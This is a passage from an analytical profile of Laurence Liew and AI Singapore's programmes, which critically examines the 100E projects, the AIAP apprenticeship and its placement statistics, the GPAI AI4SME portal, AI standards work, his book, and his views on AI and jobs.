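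The arrangement gives the apprentice a project to show employers and gives AISG labour for 100E. The company gets its system built and can try out a possible recruit. The company also takes a risk, because beginners do much of the work. AISG tries to reduce this risk by selecting apprentices carefully and putting full-time engineers in charge as mentors.

Selection for the eighteenth batch took more than four months. AI Singapore (2024) accepted applications from mid-June to mid-July, gave applicants a technical assessment over six days in July, interviewed in September and made offers in late October. The course began in January 2025 and ran for nine months for most apprentices and about a year for mature mid-career ones. Starting with the fifteenth batch, AISG split the programme into tracks for different jobs, according to AI Singapore's *AIAP Widens Singapore’s AI Talent Pool to Fuel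 Inclusive Innovation*.

By May 2026 apprentices received S$4,000 a month and could take a six-month version, according to NUS's recruitment webinar notice, *Information Session 2* (2026). They pay a fee of S$817.50. Under AI Singapore's rules, anyone who drops out or fails to meet the requirements, including 95% attendance, must repay the full sponsorship. The sponsorship covers the stipend, so someone who left in the last month of a nine-month course could owe more than S$30,000. The repayment rule presumably keeps the completion rate high and may put off people without savings.

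Liew calls himself the creator of AIAP, and the evidence supports him. He was explaining the programme in public months before the first apprentices arrived, and it grew out of his own team's need for staff. But IMDA's TechSkills Accelerator, a government skills scheme, was a partner from the start, and AISG's mentors do the daily teaching. Liew's claim to 100E is weaker. The OECD calls him its "architect" in a speaker's note, which is fair if it refers to the working rules, but the foundation had set the goal of 100 projects before he joined. In a farewell announcement, MDDI credited Ho with an instrumental part in expanding both schemes, though such announcements are generous to the person leaving.

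### Where the apprentices go

AISG usually claims, as in the NUS notice, that over 90% of graduates find AI roles within six months. But on 24 February, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that over 85% of graduates had taken AI engineering-related roles "across the economy" and the remaining 15% had joined AISG. Taken literally, this means that no graduate failed to find an AI job or went back to an old one, which is hard to believe of more than 400 people. The ministry was probably counting only graduates whose jobs AISG knew about, or using a loose definition of an AI role.

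The next day Kenneth Tiong Boon Kiat, a member of Parliament, asked what share of each recent cohort AISG itself had hired, what share of its permanent staff were former apprentices, and how the government knew that the placement rate reflected market demand. MDDI (2026) referred him to the previous day's answer, which contains no figures by cohort and no information on the make-up of AISG's staff.

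According to the ministry's figures, AISG has hired about 60 of its own graduates. Liew started the programme partly to staff his team, so these hires meet his original aim, and some of them now train others. But AISG jobs depend on public money, so they are weak evidence that companies want the graduates. If the 90% includes those jobs, the rate for outside employers may be closer to 75%. That would still be a good result, though people who pass a technical assessment and an interview would often have found work anyway. Without a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, nobody can say how much AIAP helped.

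### LearnAI and the AI Readiness Index

LearnAI is AISG's collection of courses for people who do not intend to become AI engineers. Two of its main courses date from August 2018. AI for Everyone is a free introduction, and AI for Industry was a three-month course in Python programming and basic data applications. AISG aimed to reach 10,000 people with the first and 2,000 with the second within three years. According to Liew, the introductory course was originally a way to attract companies to 100E. It has since become standard material in polytechnics, technical institutes, secondary schools and the Civil Service College.

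In 2021 Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme, counted over 55,000 students and adult learners and over 5,000 working professionals, well above both targets. The OECD's note describes more than 200,000 people as "exposed" through LearnAI. The word suits an introductory course, since attendance figures do not show what people learned or used afterwards.

The AI Readiness Index also began as a tool for 100E. Liew's team had a checklist for spotting companies that could make good use of a project, and developed it into an assessment with five pillars and 12 dimensions. It rates an organisation as AI Unaware, AI Aware, AI Ready or AI Competent. AISG can then suggest a next step, perhaps a basic course for staff at an unaware company or a 100E project for a ready one. Trade associations can run a hosted version for their members, and AISG sees only the combined results. Singapore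 Management University says Liew "co-developed" the index.

### Results, and the lack of an evaluation

The official totals have grown steadily:

| Date | Projects or companies | AI engineers trained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 70 companies | About 180 | Smart Nation Singapore |
| August 2023 | Over 100 companies | Over 300 | Liew's post |
| February 2026 | Not given | Over 400 | MDDI |
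| July 2026 | Over 300 projects | Close to 500 | MDDI |

AIAP came close to its first target of 200. In August 2023 Liew wrote that AISG was on track to graduate at least 100 to 150 apprentices a year in the near future, but later totals imply fewer than 70 a year.

The total of over 300 projects by July 2026 is harder to interpret. AISG raised its goal from 100 to 200 projects in 2020. Liew's slides of January 2024 show 822, 133 and 80, which most likely count companies engaged, projects approved and projects completed. If so, AISG would have had to finish nearly three times as many projects in the next two and a half years as in the previous six. The shorter formats make some increase plausible, but the July figure is for "AI projects" in general and probably includes work outside the standard 100E scheme.

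Neither total shows how many systems companies still use, how much money those systems saved or how many projects AISG abandoned. There seems to be no published independent evaluation of 100E or AIAP. He Ting Ru, another member of Parliament, asked in February 2026 whether AI training initiatives announced in 2022, with an extra US$50 million, had met their objectives, and how the government had judged this. MDDI replied with the number of people trained and the jobs they took, but did not say what the objectives had been.

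The government nevertheless appears to want to expand this training. Vertical Institute, a private training company, citing The Straits Times, reports a recent commitment to 800 new AI training places and 500 business projects. It also says each AIAP batch now draws over 400 applicants. Even if only some of the new places are apprenticeships, AISG would need many more mentors, and its own graduates are the obvious people to hire.

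## Outside appointments, book, public statements and recognition

Few SMEs took part in 100E, but helping SMEs adopt AI became Liew's main work abroad. He did this work through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), where AI experts from universities, companies and civil society advise governments. Fourteen countries, including Singapore, and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). GPAI had four expert groups, and Liew co-chaired the one on innovation and commercialisation.

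*Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs* (Tan, 2022), a GPAI report by one of Liew's AISG colleagues, confirms that he co-chaired the group. The other co-chair was Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of Hub France IA. Liew also led the group's SME project with Ingo Hoffmann of AI.Hamburg. In his slides, Liew dates the group post to 2022 and his work on the SME committee to 2019. A GPAI committee could not have existed as early as 2019, but France and Canada had announced the partnership by then (OECD, 2024), so he may be counting preparatory work, or the date may be a slip.

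### GPAI and the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start under an agreement with France and Canada that was due to end in December 2023. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), members could not agree on a new arrangement and extended the existing one by six months. They then had to either move the secretariat out of the OECD or merge GPAI with the OECD's own AI work. They chose the merger, which took effect in July 2024 and kept the GPAI name. The partnership's members now include 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

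*A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, said that the old GPAI had struggled with its structure, budget and mission, and predicted that the merger would fix all three.

The merger makes Liew's current title uncertain. GPAI planned to combine its experts with the OECD's network and let the secretariat reorganise the working groups, so his group may no longer exist in its old form. Singapore Technology Week's speaker's note for 2026 still lists him as the group's co-chair, but much of the wording matches an older note and may be out of date. *AI and Public Institutions*, an interview on an education website, calls him co-chair of GPAI itself. This is wrong, or at least badly abbreviated, because ministers chair GPAI's Council. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, co-chaired its meeting of 20 February 2026, according to GPAI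 (2026).

### The AI4SME portal

The SME committee thought the hardest part of adopting AI was getting started. GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group SMEs Committee Report* (2025), a summary posted some years after the work, gives three reasons: small firms could not find suppliers they trusted, did not know enough to spot a use for AI, and had no guidance on strategy. In 2021 the committee produced a website template, the AI4SME Portal, which any member country could adapt and hand to a local operator.

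A supplier registers, answers a questionnaire about its capabilities, has an interview with the operator and uploads examples of its work. An SME answers a different questionnaire, AIMIND, which rates its readiness for AI. The SME then searches the examples for a problem like its own and contacts the supplier.

AISG probably influenced the design a lot. GPAI's *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs*, the project's web page, describes the intended users as "AI unaware" and "AI aware", the two lowest grades in AISG's own readiness index. AISG was also matching companies with start-ups by 2018, when Liew told GovInsider that start-ups could register their expertise on AISG's website.

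France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal for three months from mid-June 2022. Tan counted 63 registered suppliers, but only 29 ended up with a profile. Of the 53 SMEs that took AIMIND, 27 were in Poland, where suppliers had uploaded no examples for them to search. In Singapore, suppliers had uploaded 27 examples, but only seven SMEs took AIMIND.

Only about two dozen SMEs answered a survey about AIMIND, and the organisers had recruited them largely through existing contacts. Three quarters of them found an example of AI use, and about 80% thought AIMIND was helpful. Users complained that the search engine matched exact words, so a firm that typed "vehicle" would miss an example about cars, and that AIMIND gave firms a rating but no next step. Suppliers found registration long and confusing. The test examined whether people could use the website, and Tan gives no figure for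 SMEs that went on to buy or use an AI system.

By January 2024 the portals in Poland and Singapore were live, and Liew's slides listed France, Serbia and Germany for the first half of that year.

He was still working on the problem in August 2026, when he joined an online discussion described in the Tech for Good Institute's *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia’s SMEs Need to Stay Competitive*. The participants agreed that governments should first assess a firm's readiness and then offer help suited to its industry, which is close to what AISG had been recommending for years. The institute also observed that no widely used index directly measures the readiness of SMEs, so AIMIND had evidently not become widely used in the four years it had been available.

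### Standards, technical education and NUS

Liew has also chaired Singapore's national committee on AI standards. *Why Standards Matter for AI and Big Data*, an article he wrote with Cheong, an official of the agency Enterprise Singapore, lists him as chairman of the AI Technical Committee under the Singapore Standards Council's IT Standards Committee. The Org mistakenly places the committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The mistake is easy to make because the committee represents Singapore in the joint subcommittee where ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission develop AI standards.

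The committee dates from July 2019, according to AI Singapore's *AI Standards*. It recommends international standards for use in Singapore, supports new ones and promotes awareness of them. In 2021 it contributed to an international collection of AI use cases and to Singaporean guidance on defending AI systems against attack. Liew was probably its first chairman, since his article uses 2018 figures and most likely appeared in 2019. He no longer chairs it, and IMDA's list of 7 July 2026 names Gerry Chng of KPMG and Koo Seng Meng of AISG as co-chairs.

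His term on the board of governors of the Institute of Technical Education (ITE), a public vocational college, also appears to have ended. The board advises ITE's management and helps set its direction. ITE's annual report for the 2023 financial year lists him as a member, but ITE's *Board of Governors*, updated on 11 August 2026, does not. The Org still lists him as a board member, and as an adviser to Urban AI, a think tank.

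The evidence for an adjunct associate professorship at NUS is much weaker. The Org lists NUS as a previous employer but gives no title or dates. NUS hosts AISG, so the entry may refer to his main job. His recent speaker's notes do not mention a teaching post.

### AIAP-X

AIAP-X is AISG's package for organisations that want to run the apprenticeship themselves. According to Liew's slides, it contains a recommended staffing structure, training plans for staff and apprentices, and procedures for recruitment and operations.

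Eight people run the programme's operations, including two who negotiate projects and two who help business units define what they need. A separate team of engineers mentors the apprentices, under a head with eight to ten years' experience and a master's degree or doctorate. Apprentices can be existing employees, who work on a problem from their own unit. A country that wants the programme usually lacks experienced AI engineers, so it would have to find mentors before it could train anyone.

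It is unclear which countries have adopted it. The OECD's speaker's note on Liew credits him with leading "multiple countries" to adopt AISG's programmes through AIAP-X, and the 2026 note refers to "several nations", but neither names any. On its own site, AI Singapore says only that other countries are trying to replicate the model. Thian, in *AI training needs to move from being product-centred to outcome-driven*, mentions interest from Europe and the Middle East but doesn't name any countries. Countries with AI4SME portals don't count, because the portal is a separate project. Some governments may well have bought or borrowed parts of AIAP, but there seems to be no public record of a foreign government graduating a class of apprentices through AIAP-X.

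### *AI-First Nation*

Liew describes the Singaporean model in his book *AI-First Nation: A Blueprint for Policy Makers and Organisation Leaders*. It was most likely published in late 2024, since the OECD's note, apparently written for a GPAI summit that year, already lists it, and Liew discussed it at a webinar on 24 July 2025. The publisher is unclear. The bookseller Blue Vase Books does not name one in its listing, though the ISBN starts with 981, the prefix for Singapore. According to Thian, Liew used generative AI to help write the book.

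NIICE, the Nepalese think tank that hosted the webinar, summarised his case in *In Conversation with the Author* (2025). Liew said he wrote the book because someone needed to document what had happened in Singapore, and as a guide for policymakers and heads of organisations. He argued that government, industry and universities should work together to grow a country's own talent, and that a company's staff need to understand AI before the company can make much use of it. He gave much the same advice for Nepal.

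This is a sensible account of what AISG did. It is harder to say whether the programme would work in a country with less money and no strong university to host it, especially without an independent evaluation of the results in Singapore.

The bookseller prints one endorsement, by Steven Miller, an emeritus professor at Singapore Management University and founding dean of its computing school. Miller calls the book "the best description I have seen of how to build that capacity". He knows the subject, having co-written a book on working with AI, but endorsements are meant to help sell books. The book does not seem to have any independent reviews.

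### Statements on AI and jobs

Liew often ended his introductory workshops with a slide warning the audience that AI would replace them, followed by one that read, "You will be replaced by your peers who use AI." The Peak described this in an undated profile, which must be from September 2019 or later because it mentions an event that month.

He had made a broader forecast on 4 December 2017, when he told an audience at an AI festival that, in the long run, AI would create more jobs than it took away. According to GovTech's report of the talk, he also wanted as little displacement as possible along the way, said there had to be a plan to retrain existing workers, and warned that people might not keep the jobs they had studied for.

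A few months later he gave GovInsider the example of a local cleaning company that had bought machines and, instead of firing its cleaners, paid them to learn to operate the machines. The cleaners worked faster, the company took on more work, and each worker's pay rose by S$300.

The slide is about who loses a job, whereas the forecast is about how many jobs there are. If three accountants learn to use AI and each can then do the work of three, some of them will lose their jobs, however well they use it, unless clients want three times as much accounting. The cleaning company avoided layoffs because it found more work. If it won that work from a rival that then laid off its own cleaners, the total number of jobs may not have grown.

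The usual argument for Liew's forecast is that earlier machines eliminated many occupations and people moved into new ones. That precedent is less reassuring if AI can also learn the new jobs.

Recent evidence does not settle whether he was right, partly because he set no date. Chakraborty (2026) reports in *AI needs to 'work in support of humans'* that companies across the world have cut jobs while pursuing efficiency through AI and automation. That counts against him in the short run, but layoffs are easier to see than jobs that appear gradually across many firms. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a revision of the national AI strategy, finds that most businesses and workers are still experimenting and that few have seen large returns. Most of the effect on jobs, good or bad, may therefore be still to come.

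The same document warns of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a few workers and firms pull far ahead while the rest struggle to keep up. This fits the warning on Liew's slide and suggests that telling people to learn AI will not be enough for everyone.

Singapore's leaders have become more careful about jobs. In August 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised to use AI to create better jobs and to invest in retraining (Stanciuc, 2026, *Singapore’s PM promises AI will lift workers, not leave them behind*). His promise is not evidence that the jobs will appear. In October Wong urged employers to keep mentoring junior staff (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*). Liew's slide doesn't fit junior staff well, since a graduate may use AI very well and still not find a first job. AIAP began with people in roughly that position.

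Liew does not seem to have repeated his 2017 forecast in 2025 or 2026. His more recent remarks are mostly about AI literacy. He asked Thian what good the best language models would be if 99% of citizens had no idea how to use them. He also criticised large technology companies' free courses as a means to get customers onto their platforms, and said learners often passed a multiple-choice test but could not apply what they had learned. The criticism is fair, though AISG has itself joined Microsoft and Enterprise Singapore in a scheme that includes training from Microsoft and pays up to half the cost of small firms' licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

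He told Thian that AISG would have failed if it still existed in its current form in five years, because companies should by then be able to build AI faster and more cheaply without it.

### Risk and responsible use

"People need to know that AI is not a terminator out to kill you," Liew told The Peak. He was trying to reassure people who might otherwise avoid the technology, and the remark is too brief to be a considered view of extreme risks. He does not seem to have discussed in any detail whether people could lose control of very capable AI systems, or how criminals might misuse them. This is fairly unsurprising, since his job is AI adoption and AISG has a separate director for governance.

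He has said more about ordinary responsible use. In their article, Cheong and Liew argue that standards can address gaps in performance, ethics and security, and so help companies, customers and governments trust AI. At the 2025 webinar he added that rules and standards allow people to be more innovative, a common view among people who write standards. Companies facing the cost of compliance may disagree. Participants in the August 2026 discussion concluded that a firm's obligations should depend on how risky its use of AI is, not on the firm's size. The published summary does not record what Liew himself argued.

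### Awards

The World AI Conference recognised the 100E project Kronikare, a scanner that assesses chronic wounds, as an outstanding AI project in September 2019, according to The Peak. Two Singaporean hospitals, St Andrew's Community Hospital and Kwong Wai Shiu Hospital, were using it by the time of The Peak's profile.

Both the OECD's note and the 2026 note call AIAP "award-winning", but neither names the award or who gave it. Neither lists an award to Liew personally, and there seems to be no good evidence of one. His company, eLinux, won the prize for Linux clusters in 2001.
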